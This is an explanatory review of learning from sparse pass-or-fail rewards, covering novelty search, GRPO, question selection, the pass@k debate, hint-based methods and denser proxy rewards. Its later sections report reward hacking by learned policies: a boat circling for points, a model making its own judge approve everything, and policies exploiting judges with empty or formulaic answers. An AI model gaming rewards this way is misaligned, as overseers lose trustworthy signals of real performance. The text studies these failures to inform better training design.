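Novelty search found the maze's exit after significantly fewer attempts than a search that rewarded closeness to it. In harder mazes, novelty search almost always succeeded, while the search based on closeness almost always failed. In a second experiment, simulated two-legged walkers produced by novelty search went significantly farther than those selected for distance.

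Lehman and Stanley argue that the more ambitious a goal is, the less likely a measure of closeness to it will reward the steps that lead there. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), they suggest that searching for a fixed objective "may ultimately limit what can be achieved".

The maze experiment supports the narrower claim that a substitute for the real goal can mislead. The robots were meant to reach the exit but were scored on their straight-line distance from it. Scoring them on distance along the corridors would have led them there, though a designer would need to know the maze to calculate it. The experimenters still needed the real goal to recognise when a robot had succeeded.

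Novelty search also needs a designer to decide which differences in behaviour count as novel. In a maze, the robot's final position is a good measure because the task is to reach a position. If behaviour were measured by the pattern of wheel movements, the search could keep finding new ways for the robot to spin on the spot.

The number of possible behaviours also affects how well novelty search works. If each measurement has ten distinguishable values, two measurements allow 100 behaviours and six allow a million. On the 20-switch lock, where every setting is a different behaviour, novelty search would amount to trying them all. Lehman and Stanley found that the method still worked in the maze when they added more measurements, perhaps because the walls limit what a robot can do. *Evolutionary Algorithms using Combined Objective and Novelty*, another student paper, considers mazes without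 an outer wall, where a robot can keep doing something new by wandering farther away. It proposes rewarding both novelty and closeness to the goal, because closeness is misleading and novelty works poorly when there are too many behaviours.

Lehman and Stanley themselves say that novelty search is "not a panacea". Both later helped develop Go-Explore, which looks for new places but also keeps the higher-scoring route to each one. The most successful methods on the Atari games combine novelty with the game's score in this way. This suggests that a sparse objective often needs a second source of guidance, a weaker claim than that objectives hinder search.

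### Tasks without a reset button

Simulators let an agent fail many times quickly and without damage. One of Mhammedi and Cohan's searches could use 600 million frames, which is nearly four months of continuous play, and they ran 100 searches for each game. The second phase, which trains the policy, used far more. A physical robot would need months of supervision and repairs to collect that much experience, and many of its mistakes would be irreversible.

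Some tasks outside games do allow resets. Mhammedi and Cohan point out that a language model's state is the text written so far, so a program can return to any earlier point by restoring the text up to that point. But repeating the same actions may not produce the same result. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of poker, where no sequence of actions reliably leads to a hand with two aces.

The results with resets show that a learner's failure is weak evidence that a reward is unusable. For years, standard methods scored no points on *Pitfall!*, but a search that could save and reload its progress came close to the maximum score with the same rewards. However, success with saved games does not show that a learner can succeed without them.

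As in the combination lock with visible rooms, a search in these simulated tasks can recognise progress long before the first reward, because a new room looks different from an old one and a robot's touch on an object is easy to detect. Tasks outside simulators may offer no such signs. A simulator can also contain errors that reality does not. The error that gave Go-Explore endless treasure raised its score in the game, but a robot trained on a similar error would fail as soon as it left the simulator.

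## Experiments on language models with pass-or-fail rewards

Developers often train language models on mathematics and programming problems with a verifiable reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Experiments have tested how much a model can learn this way from problems it rarely solves, and whether training enables it to solve problems that the base model could not.

### How GRPO turns scores into updates

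GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Huang and colleagues used to teach multiplication, is the most common method for this kind of training. Each update has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of questions.
2. Generate a group of G answers to each question with the current policy, often 8 or 16.
3. Score each answer 1 or 0.
4. Calculate each answer's *advantage*, which is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread).
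5. Adjust the model so that every token in an answer with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every token in an answer with a negative advantage becomes less likely.

The method also limits the size of each update. Once an update has raised the probability of a good answer, or lowered that of a bad answer, by a set proportion, changing that probability further in the same direction does not improve the objective.

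A right answer counts for more when fewer answers in its group are right. If one answer in a group of 16 is right, the average score is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the right answer has an advantage of 3.87 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.26. If eight of the 16 are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.

If all 16 answers are wrong, or all 16 are right, every score equals the average, which is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Each score minus the average is then 0, so every advantage is 0 and the question contributes nothing to the update. The standard deviation is also 0, so programs add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.

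If the model has a pass rate of p on a question, all G answers are right with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of an uninformative group is therefore

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

The table gives this chance for groups of 16, along with a quantity that limits the size of the update.

| Pass rate p | Uninformative groups | √(p(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 98.4% | 0.03 |
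| 0.01 | 85.1% | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 18.5% | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.003% | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 18.5% | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 85.1% | 0.10 |

Larger groups help only slowly. At a pass rate of 0.001, groups of 64 are still uninformative 93.8 per cent of the time.

Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, derive the limit in the last column. A right answer has probability p and an advantage of (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)). A wrong answer has probability 1 − p and an advantage of −p/√(p(1 − p)). Multiplying each probability by its advantage gives √(p(1 − p)) for right answers and −√(p(1 − p)) for wrong ones. The average gradient for the question is therefore

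√(p(1 − p)) × (R − W),

where R is the average change to the weights that would make the right answers more likely, and W is the same for the wrong answers. If no token contributes a change larger than B and no answer has more than T tokens, neither R nor W can be larger than BT, so

size of gradient ≤ 2BT × √(p(1 − p)).

At a pass rate of 0.001, this limit is about 6 per cent of its value at 0.5. It is only an upper limit, so a pass rate near 0.5 does not guarantee a useful gradient. In the chain task that Ran-Milo and colleagues analysed, the model succeeded half the time but R and W were almost the same, so it learned very little.

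Uninformative groups are common in practice. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, tested a 4-billion-parameter model on a widely used set of mathematics problems, and it solved fewer than half of them in 32 attempts at each. Alam, Piplai and colleagues (2026), in *Minerva*, trained models to classify reports of cyberattacks and software flaws, which can mean picking the one correct label from a list of 944. They tracked the *zero-solve fraction*, the share of prompts for which no answer in the group earned any reward. For one model, raising the group size from 8 to 12 lowered this fraction, but the model's average score on 12 benchmarks also fell, from 56.0 to 53.9.

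### Choosing questions by difficulty

Many training programs skip the update when all the scores in a group are equal. By then the model has already written the answers, which is the expensive part. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe's method, Goldilocks, predicts which questions will give mixed results before the model attempts them. It uses a second, smaller language model, the Selector, which reads a question and estimates √(p(1 − p)), the standard deviation of the rewards. Training repeats these steps:

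1. Draw eight questions at random.
2. Take the one with the highest estimate or, one time in five, a random one of the eight.
3. Generate 16 answers, score them and use them to train the main model with GRPO.
4. Calculate the actual standard deviation of the 16 scores, and add it to a record of the 128 most recent questions.
5. At regular intervals, retrain the Selector on this record.

The Selector can evaluate questions that the main model has never attempted. This matters because OpenMathReasoning, the main data set in the experiments, has more than three million problems, so the model attempts few of them twice. The occasional random choice gives the Selector feedback on questions it would otherwise not choose.

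Every method in the comparison had eight GPUs. Ordinary GRPO trained the model on all eight, with a learning rate and batch size that the researchers tuned for it. Goldilocks used one GPU for the Selector and seven for the model, and reduced the batch size by an eighth to match. The table shows accuracy on 5,000 problems kept out of training, after the same number of updates for both methods. The last column shows how many fewer updates Goldilocks needed to reach GRPO's final accuracy.

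| Model | GRPO | Goldilocks | Updates saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 16.02% | 20.01% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.99% | 44.56% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.00% | 56.67% | 41.9% |
| Phi-4-mini (4B) | 40.12% | 44.27% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.27% | 52.61% | 49.4% |

Goldilocks also reached GRPO's accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B in less time, even counting the time spent training and running the Selector. The researchers repeated the Qwen2.5-1.5B comparison with four random seeds, and the averages were 40.3 and 44.5 per cent, with little variation between runs.

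An older method, Prompt Curriculum Learning, predicts the pass rate itself and picks questions where it is near one half. It did worse than ordinary GRPO on four of the five models. Mahrooghi and colleagues suggest this could happen when a predictor cannot distinguish questions the model always solves from questions it never solves. If the two kinds are equally common, the best prediction of the pass rate is one half for both, so the method picks them even though the model learns nothing from either. A predictor trained on the spread of the scores would estimate zero for both.

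On a smaller data set of about 50,000 problems, where each question comes up more often, Goldilocks again beat GRPO on all five models, though one gain was only 0.3 points. A method that records the model's results on each question scored 38.9 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 36.0 for Goldilocks and 33.6 for GRPO. The experiments covered only mathematics and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

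This kind of selection saves effort on questions the model can solve, but it avoids those the model almost never solves. They become useful only if training on other questions raises their pass rates, as easy examples did in Ran-Milo and colleagues' experiments. Qu and colleagues got the opposite result with a varied set of mathematics problems. They trained a model on 256 problems it almost never solved, then repeated the training with 256 easier problems added, which it solved about 30 per cent of the time. With the easier problems included, the model began solving hard problems sooner, but its progress levelled off at a lower level than with the hard problems alone. Adding problems it solved about 60 per cent of the time gave even worse results.

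They attribute this to *ray interference*, in which policy gradient keeps improving the answers that already earn rewards and so hinders progress elsewhere. In a test with two problems, choosing an easy problem closely related to the hard one reduced the interference, but training on the hard problem alone was still faster. Ran-Milo and colleagues probably got a different result because their easy and hard problems required the same operation, repeated more times in the hard ones, whereas two competition problems may have little in common.

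Qu and colleagues also tried two ways of encouraging the model to experiment more. They added a bonus for less predictable choices of token, and separately relaxed the limit on how far an update could raise the probability of a rare success. Neither made noticeably more of the hard problems solvable than the 6 per cent or so reached by ordinary training, and in both cases the model's writing became increasingly random.

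### Whether training creates new abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that training with pass-or-fail rewards mostly helps a model find answers it could already have found with more attempts. They measure this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model's pass rate on a single problem is p, its chance of solving that problem at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

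Suppose a base model has a pass rate of 2 per cent on each of two problems, and training raises the first to 90 per cent and lowers the second to zero. Pass@1, the average accuracy on a single attempt, rises from 2 to 45 per cent. But pass@256 falls from 99 to 50 per cent, because the base model would almost certainly solve both problems within 256 attempts and the trained model can solve only one.

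Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual problems, across several families of models with up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems than the base models when each had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them at tens to hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. In a separate run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

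A model with hundreds of attempts might get some answers right by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, 24 of them with at least one valid line of reasoning. The pattern was the same in programming, where lucky guesses are unlikely because a solution has to pass every test. By contrast, a model trained to imitate the worked answers of a stronger model did better than its base model at every number of attempts.

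Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, identify one way in which GRPO can lose answers that the base model would sometimes give. An update makes the right answers in the group more likely, and since probabilities have to add up to one, other answers tend to become less likely, including right answers that did not appear in the group. Let p be the pass rate, and let t be the probability of a rare kind of right answer. The chance that a group of size G has mixed scores but no example of the rare kind is

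(1 − t)^G − (p − t)^G − (1 − p)^G.

If p is 0.5 and t is 0.01, this probability is 49 per cent for groups of 2, 92 per cent for groups of 8, 72 per cent for groups of 32 and 8 per cent for groups of 256. The risk is highest at the intermediate sizes that developers commonly use, because very small groups often produce no update and very large groups usually include the rare answer.

Results on Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, follow the same pattern:

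| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| F-GRPO, groups of 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |

F-GRPO gives less weight to questions the model already answers well. It multiplies the advantages in each group of answers by (1 − share of right answers)^γ, usually with γ = 0.5. A group with one right answer in eight keeps 94 per cent of its weight, and a group with seven right keeps 35 per cent. Across nine combinations of model and training method, the weighting raised pass@256 in mathematics by an average of 3.9 points without reducing pass@1.

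The loss of rare answers within a question explains only part of the fall in pass@k. Plyusov and colleagues also trained a model on mazes with only one accepted route, so there were no alternative right answers to lose, and pass@k could still fall during training. The model must have become worse at some mazes as it improved on others.

Their table also weakens the claim that trained models always solve fewer problems than their base models. At 256 attempts, GRPO scored above the base model with groups of 2 but below it with groups of 8. On tasks unrelated to the training, though, the base model beat every trained version at 256 attempts.

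In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) present evidence for the view of Yue and colleagues. They took text written by a base model and checked where its trained version would have chosen a different next token. The two models' choices differed on between 1 and 4 per cent of tokens, mostly where the base model was uncertain. The trained model's choice fell outside the base model's five most likely tokens at no more than 0.12 per cent of positions.

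Replacing the base model's token with the trained model's choice at every disagreement made the base model exactly as accurate as the trained one. This was bound to happen, because both models always chose their most likely token, so correcting every difference reproduces the trained model's answer. A later experiment provides better evidence. The researchers trained base models without reinforcement learning, using a few hundred of the models' own answers and changing only the choices at uncertain points. After minutes of training on one GPU, the models' results on mathematics benchmarks matched or exceeded those of full reinforcement learning. This method also needed problems that the base model solved only some of the time.

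Small changes to individual tokens can add up to an answer that the base model would almost never write. If an answer depends on 20 choices that the base model makes with probability 0.2 each, it will make all of them about once in 100 trillion attempts. The comparison of tokens shows that training makes small local changes, but it doesn't show that the base model could have solved the same problems in a realistic number of attempts. Pass@k tests more directly whether it could.

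Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, looked for a skill that the base model lacked entirely. They adapted *Manufactoria*, a 2010 puzzle game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept only tapes that contain a certain sequence of colours. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each.

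GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. The researchers then trained the model for about 100 steps on partial credit for each test passed, which raised the rate of complete solutions but left it below 1 per cent. After they switched back to the pass-or-fail reward, the rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 more steps and then rose suddenly. The final model solved nearly all the test puzzles.

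Training on puzzles about matching repeated colour patterns prepared the model for the target family without partial credit, but training on puzzles of similar difficulty that treated the colours as binary numbers did not. The model did not solve a harder family of puzzles even with partial credit.

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled everything their small models had seen by training them from scratch on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained them with GRPO on problems from one of four difficulty ranges, and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

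On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range of problems it trained on. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points when it trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved. Training on much easier or much harder problems did not have this effect. Zhang and colleagues call the productive range the model's "edge of competence". They recommend choosing training problems that the model usually fails but sometimes solves, and choosing new ones as it improves.

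They also tested whether a model could apply its skills to word problems with an unfamiliar setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When simple examples of the new setting made up 0.1 per cent or less of the original training data, reinforcement learning did not transfer the skills to it. At 1 per cent, it did, even for the longest problems, so the base model needed some familiarity with the setting but not with difficult problems in it.

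These results explain much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues used standard mathematics and programming problems. Base models have already seen many of these, so they could often solve them within 256 attempts without further training. Zhang and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues, designed problems that the base model could not solve in 128 attempts, which left room for improvement. Sun and colleagues also gave the model partial credit at first, and without it GRPO failed in their experiment too, so their result does not show that a pass-or-fail reward can teach a skill from nothing.

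The length of training may also matter. In *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified policy that chooses a single token. The expected change to a token's score is proportional to its current probability, so a good but rare token's score hardly changes at first, while a fairly good and common token quickly becomes more likely. Once the common token is close to certain, its updates shrink, and occasional samples of the better token can begin to shift the policy. Training would therefore appear to narrow the model's abilities if an experiment stopped early, but might appear to extend them if it ran longer. The later shift requires the rare token to be better than the common one. If both always lead to a right answer, they earn the same reward, so training does not favour the rare one.

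The dispute is also partly about words. A model that solves a puzzle once in 10,000 attempts has only about a 1 per cent chance of solving it in 128, so a pass@128 test would usually miss the skill, while a test with 100,000 attempts would almost certainly detect it. If training then raised the pass rate to 90 per cent, one researcher could say that training had created the ability and another that it had strengthened an existing one. In the *Manufactoria* experiment, the base model failed in all 12,800 attempts across the test puzzles. An average pass rate of one in 4,000 would very probably have produced a success, but the results don't rule out a lower rate. For training, the useful question is whether successes come often enough to learn from, because rarer successes require more computation, as in Foster and colleagues' coverage bound.

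### Starting from part of a solution

A model that never solves a problem from the beginning may still finish a solution that someone else has started, much as the backward algorithm did in *Montezuma's Revenge*. If a solution needs 20 choices and the model gets each one right half the time, supplying the first ten raises its chance of success from about one in a million to one in a thousand.

Qu and colleagues apply this to hard mathematics problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE). For each problem, they add to the prompt a short opening section of a solution written by a person or another reliable source, and tell the model to build on it. The model writes the rest and receives the usual pass-or-fail reward. They mix these prompts with the original problems so that the model also trains without help.

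POPE trains the model only on text it has written itself, not on the supplied text. Qu and colleagues found that imitating human solutions before reinforcement learning often limited later gains, and that inserting such solutions among the model's own attempts made training unstable.

The benefit has to carry over to problems without a hint, and Qu and colleagues attribute this transfer to how the model reasons. While working from a hint, the model often reconsiders earlier steps, so it passes through situations that it could also reach unaided. It can then use what it learns about finishing from those situations when it starts from the beginning.

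POPE solved 10 per cent more of the hard training problems than standard reinforcement learning when both had 16 attempts per problem. It kept its advantage when the researchers mixed in easy problems. On two sets of competition problems from 2025, the best results were 58 per cent for pass@1 and 83 per cent for pass@16, compared with 48 and 77 per cent for the model before training.

The method assumes that someone has a correct solution to each hard problem, and that a short piece of it lets the model succeed sometimes. The model must also be good at following instructions, because it has to continue reasoning that it would not have produced itself. These conditions are realistic for textbook and competition problems, but not for problems that nobody has solved.

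MinervaRL, a method from Alam and colleagues, needs only the final answer. When none of a model's eight attempts is fully correct, the method gives the model the right answer and prompts it for a short explanation that leads to that answer. Filters remove poor explanations and those that reveal that the model had seen the answer. The model then trains to produce the remaining explanations from the original prompt, alongside ordinary GRPO.

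MinervaRL lowered the zero-solve fraction below that of GRPO for all four models tested. On the 12 cybersecurity benchmarks, it scored an average of 4.3 points higher than GRPO, although one model gained only 0.4 points. On Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO scored 56.0, GRPO with extra training on the bare answers scored 57.8, and the full method scored 60.2. Training on the bare answers therefore accounted for a little under half of the improvement, and the explanations and other parts of the method accounted for the rest. In a short timing test, training with MinervaRL took 39 per cent longer than with GRPO alone.

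## Experiments with denser substitute rewards

POPE and MinervaRL keep the pass-or-fail reward and help the model earn it. The alternative is to change the reward so that some failures score higher than others. The new score is a *proxy reward*, which stands in for the real goal and can mislead the learner where the two rank attempts differently.

### Reward shaping

*Reward shaping* supplements the original reward with bonuses for signs of progress. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm used it to teach a simulated learner to ride a bicycle to a distant goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point. It earned bonuses on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

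A game's own score can have a similar flaw. In *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game, players earn points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI reported in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016) that a learner trained on this score found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there indefinitely, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the race.

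Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which bonuses are safe in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising situations. Moving from s to s′ then earns the bonus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Over a whole attempt that passes through situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the bonuses add up to

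[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and γ²Φ(s₂) and later terms cancel in the same way. After T steps, only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. The first term vanishes if the designer sets the potential at the end of an attempt to zero, or if the attempt goes on forever and γ is below 1. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the learner started. The bonuses therefore change every policy's total by the same amount, so they don't change which policy is best.

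On the bicycle, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal. With γ = 1, riding away would lose exactly as much reward as riding back would gain, so a full circle would add nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that for any bonus without this form, there is some environment and original reward for which the bonus makes the wrong policies best. A designer who knows the environment may still find a bonus of another form that works, but has no general guarantee.

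The same cancellation makes safe shaping useless for a language model that receives one total score per answer. All the answers to a question start from the same prompt, so shaping adds the same −Φ(s₀) to each total, and GRPO removes this constant when it subtracts the group's average. A group in which every answer is wrong still produces no update. Shaping can help a learner that uses the timing of each reward, such as one that learns to predict future reward from each state. Partial credit for whole answers must raise some totals relative to others, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover it.

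### Partial credit for language models

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) compared partial credit with pass-or-fail rewards on two deliberately small tasks. In the first, a model had to produce one particular film quotation. With a pass-or-fail reward, the outcome depended on how often the model already produced the quotation. Qwen2-7B went from 3.5 to 99.9 per cent, Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.5 to 10 per cent, and Qwen3-8B, which never produced the line in 10,000 attempts, stayed at zero.

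The researchers then based the reward on *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. This raised Qwen3-1.7B to nearly 50 per cent. But when they first taught a model the quotation through supervised training, edit distance produced fewer exact matches than the pass-or-fail reward. A near miss receives almost as much reward as the exact line, so correcting the last few errors adds little.

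The second task was a single competition problem that asks how many pairs of whole numbers satisfy an equation. A language model gave credit for up to five intermediate results, with much larger rewards for the later ones. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 128 attempts, from three starting points.

| Reward | Ordinary model | First trained on the answer | First trained to avoid the answer |
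|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 26.6% | 0% |
| Pass or fail | 10.2% | 85.9% | 0% |
| Credit for steps | 92.2% | 86.7% | 0% |

The ordinary model almost always succeeded when it received credit for steps, and almost always failed without it. Its solutions combined partial steps in ways that differed from the reference solution. The model trained to avoid the answer never reached it, but its partial credit rose steadily to about 0.6, so it was learning something that the pass rate did not reflect. The experiment tested the model on the problem it had trained on, and the marking scheme depended on having a known solution. The results show that step-level credit can get learning started, but not that the model became better at mathematics in general.

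Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, used partial credit on a much larger scale. They trained a model with 122 billion parameters to carry out long tasks in a Linux terminal, such as finding and repairing a fault in a program. Each task comes with a set of automatic checks, and the reward is

r = P/20,

where P is the number of checks passed. Half of the tasks have no more than about four checks, while the largest have around 35. Yang and colleagues chose the number of checks over the fraction because they had written more checks for harder tasks. Passing 10 of 20 earns 0.5 and passing 2 of 4 earns 0.1, although the fraction is the same. They compared three training runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a separate set of 89 tasks.

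| Reward | Training tasks | Score before | Best score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 14,601 converted tasks | 43.8% | 47.2% |
| Credit per check | 37,484 synthetic tasks | 49.4% | 59.9% |
| Credit per check | 15,000 selected synthetic tasks | 49.4% | 64.0% |

The gains were 3.4, 10.5 and 14.6 points. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these runs do not isolate the effect of the reward. The pass-or-fail run also used different tasks, a weaker starting model and a less stable training set-up. Their results also show that the training method matters. With the same reward and the selected tasks, GRPO scored 51.7 per cent after both 10 and 20 steps, while the main run reached 56.2 per cent after 10. The main run used PPO with a *critic*, a second network that predicts the final score from a partial attempt, which helps assign credit to individual actions.

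Counting checks also gave the model a way to game the reward. In experiments with a smaller model, attempts kept getting longer as the model tried to pass more checks. The researchers watched for this in the large run and did not see it. They had also removed tasks with leaked tests, shortcuts or weak checks, though the checks still ran inside the environment the model controlled.

Even accurate partial credit changes which risks are worth taking. Suppose a task has 20 checks. A cautious approach always passes 15 of them and never solves the task, while a bold approach passes all 20 half the time and none otherwise. If the reward is the fraction of checks passed, the cautious approach averages 0.75 and the bold one 0.5. A pass-or-fail reward favours the bold approach, which averages 0.5 while the cautious one averages 0.

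### Scoring every step

The marker in the competition problem was a simple *process reward model*, a model that scores the steps of an answer and sometimes also its result. Clay and colleagues could list the steps that deserved credit because they had only one problem, but a general process reward model has to score steps that are new to it.

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried using a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps, to train DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model it released in 2025. It gave three reasons for abandoning the approach. First, it is hard to define what counts as a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labelling was not reliable enough and human labelling does not scale. Third, a policy trained against a process reward model learns to exploit it, and retraining the reward model takes more computing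 power and complicates training. DeepSeek still found such models useful for ranking finished answers, but did not think the benefit in training justified the extra computation.

Later experiments support the third reason. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one, a policy lost 43 per cent of the reward it had gained from a process reward model when researchers rephrased its answers, so much of the gain came from wording. In another, training on such a model's scores reduced a small language model's accuracy on school mathematics from 71 to 31 per cent. Using the process reward model only when every answer in a group was wrong avoided that failure.

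*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) gets finer scores from an ordinary language model without training it. A model asked to rate an attempt from 1 to 5 assigns a probability to each rating, and the usual method keeps only the most likely one. The paper instead averages the ratings, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives one attempt a 60 per cent chance of a 5 and a 40 per cent chance of a 4, the score is 4.6. A second attempt with chances of 55 and 45 per cent scores 4.55, whereas the usual method would rate both as 5.

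On one pair of attempts to speed up a database query, the usual method produced a tie in 88 of 100 evaluations. The weighted average on a 20-point scale produced no ties, and scored the correct attempt higher 77 times and the wrong one higher 23 times. The usual method never scored the wrong attempt higher, so part of the improvement comes from forcing a choice. Across many pairs of attempts at terminal tasks, the weighted average's accuracy reached about 78 per cent. Using it to pick the best of five finished attempts raised a model's success rate on Terminal-Bench V2 from 83.1 to 86.5 per cent, compared with 92.1 per cent for a perfect selector.

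The same scores helped less consistently in training. A robot learning to handle a ketchup bottle in simulation needed about 1.8 times fewer steps to reach a given success rate, and its final success rate was 76 per cent instead of 69. On mathematics problems, the reduction was only about 1.1 times. For the robot, Kwok and colleagues added the progress score itself at every step, without a potential function to make the bonuses cancel. A robot could therefore collect more reward by staying in a position where the task looks nearly finished, although they do not report this happening.

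The score is also an imperfect guide to progress, because it tends to rise during an attempt even when the attempt will fail. In terminal tasks, the rank correlation between a step's position and its score was 0.77 for failed attempts and 0.85 for successful ones.

### Written feedback

A comment on a failed answer can contain far more information than a number. In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on programming problems without such comments, using GRPO with groups of four answers. The model earned almost no reward for about 600 steps, and 74 per cent of groups produced no update.

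Their method, Bi-NAC, uses two language models, an actor that solves problems and a critic that comments:

1. The actor writes a first answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the answer, and writes feedback.
3. The actor writes a second answer with the feedback in view.
4. An automatic check scores the second answer 1 or 0.
5. Training uses this score to update both models, so the critic learns to write comments that lead to correct revisions.

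Earlier methods usually kept the critic fixed or trained it for some other purpose. The untrained actor solved 26.2 per cent of MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. GRPO without feedback raised this to 36.6 per cent, adding a fixed critic gave 39.6 per cent, and training the critic together with the actor gave 46.6 per cent.

The last two results are the fairest comparison, because both systems have a critic. Part of the advantage over plain GRPO comes from having a second model and a second attempt. Singh and colleagues partly address this by comparing their two models, which total 2 billion parameters, to a single 3-billion-parameter model trained by GRPO. The single model scored 41.4 per cent.

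Written feedback leaves the reward unchanged, so it avoids the distortions of partial credit. It can still be wrong, or correct but useless to the actor. The critic's reward depends only on whether the revision succeeds, so the critic would also earn a reward by solving the problem itself and putting the solution in its comment.

### Rubrics and model judges

For tasks with no automatic check, a language model can judge an answer against each requirement in a list called a *rubric*. If a prompt asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", an answer that meets two of the three requirements receives a reward of 2/3.

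A rubric can reduce random errors in judging by averaging one verdict per requirement. A single yes-or-no verdict has a variance of at most 1/4, while the average of K verdicts with independent errors has a variance of at most 1/(4K), or 1/20 for five requirements. In practice a judge's errors are often correlated, so the benefit is smaller. Partial credit also gives incomplete answers a positive score, and adding more requirements does not remove that bias.

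In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) measured both how much such rewards helped and how much the model gamed them. They chose instructions that a program could check, such as length limits and required keywords, but used the program only for evaluation and trained on a judge's verdicts. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the checklists in advance. The table shows the model Command R7B's scores on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with such instructions, after 500 training steps.

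| Source of the reward | IFEval |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 73.9% |
| Judge with 20 billion parameters | 84.2% |
| Judge with 120 billion parameters | 85.0% |
| The checking program itself | 88.9% |

Training with the larger judge therefore achieved about three-quarters of the gain from exact checks. Results also depended on the checklists. In shorter runs with this judge, the model reached 81.0 per cent with checklists it had written itself before training, 84.0 per cent with DeepSeek-R1's, and 86.6 per cent with the true list of requirements.

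Reward gaming appeared when one model both wrote and judged the answers. Training raised the reward by making the judge more lenient rather than by improving the answers, and the model began to approve almost everything. Its measured reward rose while its IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent within 400 steps.

When the judge was a frozen copy of the starting model, the score stayed at 73.8 per cent after 200 steps. The weak judge was therefore enough to prevent improvement, but the score collapsed because training changed the judge. To prevent the collapse, Dash and colleagues also trained the model on judgements with known answers, and penalised it for approving items in answers that had failed overall. With these safeguards and repeated votes, the model reached 77.0 per cent, still well below the result with a separate, stronger judge.

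A policy can also learn to exploit weaknesses in a separate judge. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the judge tended to approve answers that began like reasoning. By the end, 94 per cent of the policy's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

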